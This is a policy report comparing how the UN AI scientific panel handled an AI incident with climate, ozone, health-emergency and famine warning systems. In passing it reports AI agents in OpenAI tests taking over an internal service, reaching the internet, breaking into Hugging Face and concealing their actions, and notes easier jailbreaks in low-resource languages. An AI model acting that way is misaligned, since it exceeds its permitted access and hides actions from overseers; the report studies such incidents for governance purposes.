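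The charge of opacity is harder to answer from the brief itself. The Panel has published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promises to keep earlier versions online, so readers will be able to follow its corrections. This does not address the critics' earlier complaint about members' declarations of interest.

The critics also suspect hype. They say that AI companies present their own testing failures as startling machine behaviour, and that competitors were quick to report similar failures. Bengio had said two weeks earlier that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the behaviours. "Many" seems an overstatement for this incident, because METR's is the only independent investigation the Panel names among its sources. Still, a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to invent a story in which its own staff missed the signs for weeks.

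### The Security Council takes up the subject

On 23 September, two days after the brief, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened it. The brief was at most one reason for the meeting; the Center also mentions breaches of government systems by AI agents and growing calls to slow AI development. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

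The Council heard from Bengio and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) records that the Council also heard from Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. OpenAI would have been an obvious early user of such a system. Amodei proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

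Bengio went well beyond the brief. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* includes calls for governments to license frontier AI, for developers to carry liability insurance, and for a common definition of AI incidents with a shared reporting mechanism. He also said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. In July the Co-Chairs had told journalists that recommendations were not their role. Bengio is entitled to his opinions, and he published the speech on his own website, but both Reuters and Xinhua introduced him as the Panel's Co-Chair. A government that opposes licensing could now more easily dismiss the Panel's findings as advocacy.

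At least two permanent members of the Council showed little interest in a strong global mechanism. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service). Britain's foreign secretary, by contrast, wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better at preventing AI accidents.

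The Panel's next brief dealt instead with how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary that the UN Innovation Network posted on 20 November. The brief's one safety finding is that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The rest responds to many developing countries' wish for help with access to AI. Thematic briefs are evidently used for more than warnings, so a government cannot treat the arrival of one as a sign of danger.

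### A review with a warning attached

The brief lacked most features of an alert. The Panel did not assign the danger a level or address the brief to particular officials. A hospital's head of security could learn from it that AI agents may conceal what they are doing, but not whether to disconnect anything that week.

The Panel could in principle have issued a short notice in late July, saying what OpenAI had disclosed and what kinds of organisation might face similar attacks. Other AI companies could have used it to check their own tests. But the notice would have relied on one company's outline of events, and it might have got details wrong because they were still changing. After its initial visit, METR went back to OpenAI twice to clear up questions about the data and to obtain a fuller set of transcripts.

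The 40-member Panel produced its brief 26 days after the full account, which was quick given those constraints. The brief gave countries without their own AI experts an assessment of the incident that did not come from OpenAI, and it reached them while their leaders were in New York. But it did not trigger any follow-up. The Global Dialogue, where governments are due to discuss the Panel's work, next meets in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That is about eight months after the brief and ten months after the attack.

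## How have scientific panels on climate, ozone and AI safety worked?

Three other scientific bodies have balanced speed and influence differently from the Panel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) spends years on each report and gets nearly every government to agree to its summary. The expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, advise governments that can tighten the treaty's controls quickly. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, comes out every year without any government's approval.

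### How the climate panel produces a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists from many countries assess published studies for it, and governments take part before, during and after the writing. The IPCC (2013) prescribes these steps for a major report:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to have the report, what it will cover and when it is due.
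2. Governments and observer organisations propose authors. The IPCC's elected officers choose among them, aiming for a range of views and regions.
3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks.
4. The authors revise it, and experts and governments review the second draft for at least eight weeks.
5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments comment in writing once more on its summary for policymakers.
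6. Government delegates meet the authors, approve the summary line by line and accept the full report.

Acceptance is much weaker than approval. Governments accept the chapters, which can run to more than 1,000 pages, as a balanced account without discussing each line. Apart from minor edits, any later changes to the chapters must be needed to keep them consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024). Wording negotiated for the summary can therefore lead to changes in the scientific chapters.

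Full IPCC assessments take years. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts six in 37 years, and the sixth took from 2015 to 2023. The two main reviews alone normally last 16 weeks, longer than the time between the Hugging Face breach and the Panel's brief. The IPCC also has a shorter format, the technical paper, but it may use only material from existing IPCC reports and the studies they cite. It must also go through two rounds of review, so even this format could not have dealt with a new incident.

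### What "likely" means

IPCC authors use fixed terms for uncertainty, known as calibrated language. One set of terms expresses probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 per cent |
| Likely | 66 to 100 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10 per cent |
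| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1 per cent |

The authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the studies agree.

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of global warming used both scales in one finding. It stated with high confidence that warming was "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continued at the current rate. "Likely" meant a chance of at least about two in three, which left up to one chance in three that warming would reach that level earlier or later. "High confidence" meant that the authors thought the evidence for this forecast was good. An event can be given a high probability with low confidence, for example if a single untested model puts its chance at 95 per cent.

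O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, calls the IPCC's language for uncertainty highly specialised, and outsiders misread it. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intended. Printing the intended probabilities next to the words reduced the misreading.

AI assessors could use the confidence scale even where they cannot give a probability. For example, the Panel could have stated in its September brief how confident it was in each step from the breach to a wider danger, so that governments could see which step it was least sure of.

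### What governments' approval gains and costs

*Governmental Approval* draws on De Pryck's observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022. Approving a summary usually takes a week. Staff project the text on a screen, and delegates propose changes while the summary's authors judge whether each change fits the science. If a few countries object to a sentence, they may settle the matter with the authors in a corner of the room. A harder dispute goes to a separate group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

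Delegates cannot easily add or reword text without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But governments can agree among themselves to delete a passage. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a compromise the next day.

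The main benefit is that governments find it hard to dispute findings they have approved. Diplomats can treat the summary as common ground in climate negotiations, and campaigners have used it as evidence in court. Approval also gives a say to countries that supply few of the authors. Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that the United States, Germany and Britain provided 34 per cent of the summaries' drafting authors in the two most recent assessments. Developing countries have used the approval meetings to contest how these authors describe responsibility for emissions. However, this works best for governments with plenty of experts. In an older IPCC survey, 32 per cent of respondents from developing and post-communist countries had not reviewed any of the reports it covered, compared with 13 per cent of those from developed countries.

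A government that approves a report's summary may still disagree with the findings or fail to act on them. After governments approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report in 2018, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

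Governments also try to weaken statements that could harm their interests. In 2014, while negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income group. Frustrated authors suggested that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* describes the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakening the message of the 2023 summary. Governments also approve the outline, so disputes can begin years earlier. Some oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" at that stage. Merner (2025), in *Delays and Disagreements*, reported from a planning meeting in Hangzhou that delegates had weakened scientific language there too.

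Two studies do not fully fit the view that scientists write plainly and governments water down the result. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, who found the IPCC's summaries about as readable as other professionally edited ones. In the one summary they followed throughout, its authors made most of the revisions before the approval meeting, largely to improve clarity and rigour. Chris Field, a member of the team, had helped to lead an IPCC assessment, so he was partly judging his own work. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports a study by Galiani and colleagues, who had three AI models score IPCC texts and found more extreme conclusions in the policymakers' summaries than in the technical ones. This does not show that governments made the conclusions more extreme, because the summaries' authors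 choose what goes into the first draft.

Government approval seems to do little harm to the central physical findings but much more to statements about who is responsible. This is a serious drawback for an AI warning. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach named OpenAI and described its failures. In a line-by-line negotiation, those sentences would have been an obvious target for any government that wanted to protect its companies.

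### The ozone panels and a treaty that could change

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Three panels now do this work. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and the third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals responsible. The technology panel has drawn many experts from companies that made or used those chemicals, because these experts knew which substitutes worked. Governments negotiate the controls after receiving the scientific panel's report, but they do not negotiate its findings line by line.

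Governments tightened these controls quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve the production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the century. The first panels reported in 1989. In 1990 governments decided that developed countries should phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Governments could move this fast because the treaty distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided the majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notification, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which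 binds only the countries that ratify it.

The power to adjust limits made it easier for governments to act on incomplete evidence, because they could start with modest cuts and strengthen them later. A similar arrangement might suit AI, where any list of dangerous capabilities will need frequent revision. But it requires a binding agreement with limits that can be adjusted. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which has no controls to tighten in response to the Panel's evidence. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body.

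### How scientists caught an illegal gas

Under the ozone treaty, independent measurements also revealed a problem that governments' reports had missed. Governments had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, worldwide by 2010, and their reports put production at close to zero. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and suspected that someone was making the gas again.

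Scientists could detect the rise in CFC-11 emissions because the gas stays in the air for decades and spreads around the globe, so instruments on a remote mountain can pick up emissions from a hidden factory. But they could trace the source only to eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in China had admitted using the gas. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government increased inspections and enforcement. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

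Detection took much longer than the response. About five years passed between the start of the rise and the first published warning, partly because scientists had to rule out innocent explanations, such as leaks from old foam and changes in winds. Emissions then fell within about a year. Governments had already banned the production, so they did not have to debate whether it was acceptable. Many regions had no station close enough to trace emissions, so Rigby and colleagues could account for only about half of the global increase.

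In frontier AI, the test results that developers choose to share are the counterpart to the governments' mistaken production reports, but there is no counterpart to the air samples. When a company uses a new model only on its own computers, no laboratory abroad can measure what the model can do. Outsiders may find out only when its agents attack them, as Hugging Face did in July.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

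The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report more than two years before he became Co-Chair of the UN Panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Each country that had attended the Bletchley summit nominated an adviser, as did the UN. The advisers had to meet at least twice during the work on each report and comment on drafts. If they could not agree, the Chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

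The second edition follows much the same model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that the advisers, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed a draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept. China was among the countries that nominated advisers, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was not. The report can continue without American support, but the US government has less reason to treat its findings as agreed.

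Even an annual edition proved too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that significant changes can occur within months, sometimes weeks. They published this shorter report in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. Over the previous year, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete in half of their attempts had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours. A second update, on how developers manage risks, followed in November. AAP reported in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that it was uncertain how well these frameworks worked.

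Bommasani, who later joined the writers of the second edition, calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. But he argues that it does not form a scientific consensus, whereas the IPCC does so through years of structured discussion. He would like NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on that task. A consensus would probably carry more weight with governments. For a warning, though, it matters more that experts report a danger while they still disagree about it, which a synthesis with recorded dissent allows.

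The report and the UN Panel partly divide the subject between them. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Panel's broader assessments. It omits bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. It still covers biological and chemical weapons, whose military aspects the Panel leaves out.

The two bodies share people and ideas, though. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, helps to run the report's secretariat, and several members of its community contributed to the Panel's July report. The idea of an "evidence dilemma" appears in both publications. This overlap lets the Panel draw on the work of more than 100 experts, but governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

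The report's long-term home is also undecided. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until participating countries agree on a suitable international home. Moving the report to the UN, one candidate, would widen its membership but could also expose it to the disputes over government influence that shaped the Panel.

### Which features would suit AI

| | IPCC | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report |
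|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The expert authors | The Chair and the writers |
| Usual interval | Five to seven years | Up to four years | One year, with shorter updates |
| Main evidence | Research using public measurements | Air samples and industry data | Published research and developers' tests |
| What governments can do with it | Negotiate climate agreements | Adjust binding controls | Use it as they see fit |

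Short updates, recorded dissent and stated levels of confidence would all suit a fast-moving risk, and the Panel could adopt them under its present mandate, without a treaty. Giving a Chair the final say over a draft could also shorten arguments, although the Panel's 40 members might reasonably resist giving two Co-Chairs that power.

Line-by-line approval works when the basic facts about a danger stay current for longer than it takes to negotiate a text. The main findings on global warming do not go out of date in six years, but a finding about what AI agents can do may be out of date within six months. Governments could gain some ownership of the Panel's work with less delay by agreeing in advance on its methods and the terms it uses for uncertainty, and leaving the findings to the experts. They might still fight over the methods, as they have over IPCC outlines, but that dispute would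 not hold up an urgent warning.

The ozone panels' success is the hardest to copy because anyone with the right instruments could measure CFC-11, a treaty already banned it, and governments were willing to enforce the ban. Faster reports cannot replace these conditions. If the scientists had relied on factories to report their own emissions, publishing every month would not have helped them find the CFC-11.

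## How does the World Health Organization decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, issues alerts, unlike the climate, ozone and AI safety panels, which only assess evidence. It works under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state and cover every step from a local clinic's report to a global alert.

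Governments wrote the current version of the International Health Regulations in 2005. The earlier rules required reports of only three diseases (cholera, plague and yellow fever), so no country had to report SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, when it spread abroad from southern China in 2003. The new rules cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. They also created a formal alert, the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), which WHO declared eight times between 2009 and 2024.

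### What a government must report

According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, governments' basic duties are to report public health events, name an office to deal with WHO, and maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks.

To decide whether an event needs reporting, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. They must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other events they answer four questions:

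- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Suppose doctors in a port city see ten cases of pneumonia that no test can explain. Nobody has died, but the cases are unusual and ships leave the port every day, so the government has to report them. It doesn't need to know the cause or believe that there is an emergency.

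The threshold for an international alert is much higher than the threshold for reporting an event. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Keeping the two thresholds separate is probably the best idea in the Regulations, because a government can report an event without conceding that it is an emergency, and a report that leads nowhere does little harm.

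| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a report of an urgent event | The national government | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | The national government | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Reply when WHO asks about an unofficial report | The national government | 24 hours |
| Try to agree on whether the event is an emergency | The Director-General and the affected government | 48 hours |
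| Decide | The Director-General | None |

These time limits are less strict than they look. The 24 hours for notifying WHO begin only once officials have assessed the event, so the limit does not apply to an outbreak that nobody has noticed. The Director-General, who heads WHO, has no deadline for deciding whether an outbreak is an international emergency.

### When a government stays silent

WHO can use news stories, doctors' messages or information from neighbouring countries without waiting for an official report, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them before acting. Under the old text, if that government then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "may" tell other countries what it knows. The amended text changes "may" to "should", as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

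WHO needed its right to use unofficial reports at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, it learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health commission and from an online disease-reporting network. It asked China to verify the reports on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, after the deadline, but WHO could not penalize it for the delay.

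With a few exceptions, WHO may not share what a government tells it about an outbreak with other governments until WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local control is likely to fail. This confidentiality makes it easier for governments to report frankly, but it can keep other countries uninformed during the weeks when preparing would cost least.

### Who makes the decision

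The Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency, usually after hearing from an Emergency Committee, which only advises. He or she picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be a nominee of the affected country. That country may present its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed. WHO publishes the committee's views with the decision.

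A declaration comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers. These recommendations do not bind governments and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The speed of the process has varied enormously.

| Outbreak | First report to WHO, or laboratory confirmation | Declaration | Days between | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour at its first meeting |
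| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided on 22 and 23 January, in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against in June, divided in July |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda | 14 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 3 | In favour, two days after the declaration |

### Too late in 2014, divided in 2020 and 2022

In 2014, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that it was out of control. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials discussed a declaration that month but worried about angering the affected countries. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It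 proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could issue a warning without declaring a full emergency.

On 22 January 2020, the committee split over whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. Some members thought it was too early to say so, since WHO knew of only a handful of cases outside China. They met again the next day and still disagreed, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, the virus had spread between people in several other countries. The committee supported a declaration, and Tedros made one that day.

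The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared an emergency. It was much more critical of national governments and called February a lost month, because many of them waited to see what would happen instead of preparing. Their delay of several weeks did more harm than WHO's eight-day delay.

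The 2022 mpox decision shows that the Director-General has the final say. At the committee's second meeting, nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured one. The disease had caused few deaths and was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, and members worried about stigma. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had acted without the committee's support. His main reasons were that the virus was spreading fast and in ways scientists did not yet understand. This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty in an alert system, but it makes the system depend heavily on the Director-General's judgement.

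The committee's split is partly due to loosely worded criteria, which let experts look at the same figures and disagree about whether an event is "extraordinary". Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein analysed 101 committee statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* and found that the statements have become more detailed since COVID-19. The paper still calls for a standard interpretation of the criteria.

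### The fastest declaration, and its limits

In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before the committee had met. WHO (2026) records that no Director-General had done this before. The Regulations permit it if the affected governments agree, and he had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he applied the criteria one by one. He cited eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC, two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola virus. He also acknowledged considerable uncertainty about how many people had the disease.

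Even so, the warning came late. WHO (2026) dates the presumed first patient's first symptoms to 25 April, 19 days before a laboratory confirmed the virus. Health workers had not suspected Ebola, partly because other diseases with similar symptoms were circulating. The formal decision then took three days. Making it in one day would have helped far less than noticing the outbreak a week earlier.

The epidemic became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. By 17 November there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which names insecurity in the DRC as the greatest obstacle to a wider response. When the committee met again in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commends its rapid control of the disease. Both countries were under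 the same alert. Uganda had far fewer cases to begin with, but the difference suggests that an alert's value depends on what its recipients are able to do.

### Why governments hide outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak suffers economic losses at once, while other countries get most of the benefit. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in trade and tourism after cholera broke out there in 1991, and India lost well over a billion dollars after reporting plague in 1994. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and their government promptly told WHO. Within days dozens of countries had barred travellers from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained, with good reason, that they were punishing it for good science.

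The Regulations are meant to prevent this. Governments may go beyond WHO's recommendations only if they have scientific grounds, and they must explain any measure that seriously disrupts travel or trade. WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot force them to. Stocking's panel found that during the West African epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

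Much the same happened in 2026. WHO advised on 17 May that "no country should close its borders". The United States announced entry restrictions the next day, according to the CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the region on 19 May, and Canada followed a week later, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). Uganda closed its border with the DRC despite WHO's objections (AJMC, 2026). On 31 May Tedros urged governments to reconsider, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*. Six weeks later the United States instead tightened its rules, blocking even its own citizens in the DRC from flying home on commercial flights. The EU, which saw little risk to its population, did not join in.

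### Do declarations change what governments do?

Governments do respond to declarations, though often not in the way WHO wants. Reuters attributes the 2026 travel measures to the declaration, but some governments would presumably have acted on news of the outbreak alone. There is less evidence that declarations bring help. PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency* reports that experts thought the 2024 mpox declaration had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to African countries quickly. After the August 2014 declaration, foreign governments sent troops, money and medical teams to West Africa. But by then Ebola had also reached Nigeria and infected American aid workers, so nobody can say how much the declaration itself contributed.

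Advice tailored to different groups of countries may be more useful than the declaration itself. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as "very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and its region, and "low" for everyone else, and gives separate recommendations for each group. Health ministers in Peru and South Sudan could both see at once what the alert meant for them. This approach would also suit AI warnings, given the objection that countries differ greatly in their exposure.

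### A higher level, but no lower one

For 20 years the alert was either on or off. Stocking's panel wanted a level below a full emergency, and in 2021 a committee reviewing the Regulations suggested a public notice for events that needed urgent attention but did not meet the criteria for an emergency. When governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, they considered and rejected an "early action alert" of this kind, and instead added a level above the existing emergency.

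The new level, a pandemic emergency, is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The first three are that the disease is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth is that it requires a rapid international response involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General decides on a pandemic emergency in the same way as on any other PHEIC, and it also leads only to non-binding recommendations.

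A stronger signal has some value. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the word had no legal force, yet many governments took it more seriously than the emergency declaration six weeks earlier. But reviewers had asked for a way to warn earlier, and the new level that governments created does not provide one. It would not have helped on 22 January 2020, when the committee could not agree that there was an emergency at all.

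The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Governments did not have to ratify them, because an amendment binds every party that does not reject it within ten months. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven needed their parliaments' approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected on political grounds, mainly national sovereignty. The opt-out rule allows the law to change faster than a treaty could change it, but for now governments are working under different versions.

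The United States also left WHO itself in January 2026. It had been the largest donor, and WHO's members cut the budget for 2026 and 2027 to $4.2 billion, about a fifth below the original plan. Americans can still read WHO's alerts, since WHO publishes them. The greater loss may be the information that WHO receives from the United States. The Regulations allow states outside WHO to take part but do not specify what happens when a member leaves, so it is unclear whether the United States still has to report outbreaks. If a dangerous new strain of influenza appeared on an American farm, WHO might have to rely on the United States to report it voluntarily.

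### What an AI system could borrow

The low bar for reporting is the part of the Regulations that would transfer most easily to AI. By 5 July 2026 OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a test had taken over an internal software service. This was unexpected, and because the agents had also found ways onto the internet, there was arguably a risk to others. Under a rule like Annex 2, answering yes to two of its questions would have made a report due within a day, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff would not have needed to understand the full significance of what they had seen, though they might still have answered no in good faith.

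Contact points staffed day and night would also be easy to copy for AI. An office that had received reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected the reports sooner than the companies did. Publishing the reasons for each decision, letting recommendations expire, and giving different countries different advice would need little change either. It would be harder to decide who should have the Director-General's role.

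A right like WHO's to use unofficial reports would be much less useful for AI. In an outbreak, doctors, journalists and neighbouring countries notice that people are ill. If a company is still using a model only internally, unofficial reports would have to come from its employees. The Regulations would not protect them well, because WHO may withhold a source's identity from governments only when it can justify doing so. An early-warning system for AI would have to keep sources confidential by default.

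The duty to notify is the hardest part of the health system to apply to AI. In health, this duty falls on governments, which run or regulate the clinics where patients first appear. AI companies usually learn of a danger before governments do, so an international duty on governments would achieve little unless national laws also required companies to report to their governments. AI investigators also have no test as decisive as the laboratory test that identified the Ebola virus in eight samples from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

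AI companies would have the same reason to stay silent as governments facing an outbreak. A developer that reported a dangerous failure could lose customers to a rival that kept quiet about a similar one, much as South Africa lost visitors because it reported Omicron first. Confidential early reports would reduce that risk, but only until the alert went out.

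## How do famine, nuclear and asteroid scales turn evidence into a level of alarm?

WHO long had only one level of alert, but specialists in famine, nuclear accidents and asteroids use scales with several levels and set in advance what evidence each one requires. But the scales measure different things. Analysts rate a famine while people are dying, nuclear regulators usually rate an accident after it has happened, and astronomers rate a possible impact that will probably never happen.

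### The five phases of hunger

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is both a scale and the partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and others that runs it. Analysts place each area in one of five phases. The figures below come from USAID (2022), then the US government's aid agency, and IPC (2025).

| Phase | Households | Young children with acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
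|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | More than 80 per cent in phase 1 | Under 5 per cent | Under 1 |
| 2. Stressed | At least 20 per cent in phase 2 or worse | 5 to 10 per cent | Under 1 |
| 3. Crisis | At least 20 per cent in phase 3 or worse | 10 to 15 per cent | Under 1 |
| 4. Emergency | At least 20 per cent in phase 4 or worse | 15 to 30 per cent | 1 to 2 |
| 5. Famine | At least 20 per cent with an extreme lack of food | 30 per cent or more | 2 or more |

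An area is in famine only if it passes all three thresholds in the last row. In a town of 100,000 people, that means about 20,000 with almost nothing to eat and at least 20 deaths a day from hunger or from disease made worse by it.

The IPC can classify a household as phase 5, which it calls "Catastrophe" for households, even if the area is not in famine. In June 2024, for example, about 343,000 people in Gaza were in phase 5, according to a table by the World Peace Foundation (2024), but reviewers found only a risk of famine there.

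The strict definition stops governments and charities from using the word "famine" loosely. However, a rising death rate is the last of its three signs to appear, after families run out of food and their children waste away. A classification of famine therefore comes too late for many people. The IPC also publishes projections and statements that an area is at risk.

### How the IPC decides that there is a famine

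A national team of analysts, usually from the government, UN agencies and aid organisations, first tries to agree on a phase for each area. If the evidence points to famine, or the analysts disagree about it, the case goes to the Famine Review Committee. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* describes the committee as a panel of up to seven independent experts, established in 2014. The Center values naming the experts behind each decision because this records who was responsible.

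The committee can overrule the national team. In late 2020 the team in South Sudan put Pibor County in phase 4, but the committee studied additional evidence and concluded that the western part was probably in famine. It had too little evidence to classify the eastern part (IPC, 2020).

Data are often missing because the worst hunger tends to occur where fighting keeps survey teams out. The IPC therefore grades the evidence separately from the hunger. FEWS NET, a famine-monitoring network that the US government funds, explains in *Integrated Phase Classification* that famine "with solid evidence" means analysts have clear evidence for all three thresholds. Famine "with reasonable evidence" means they have clear evidence for two, and other information suggests the area has probably passed the third. FEWS NET (2024) still lists an older label for such cases, "Famine Likely".

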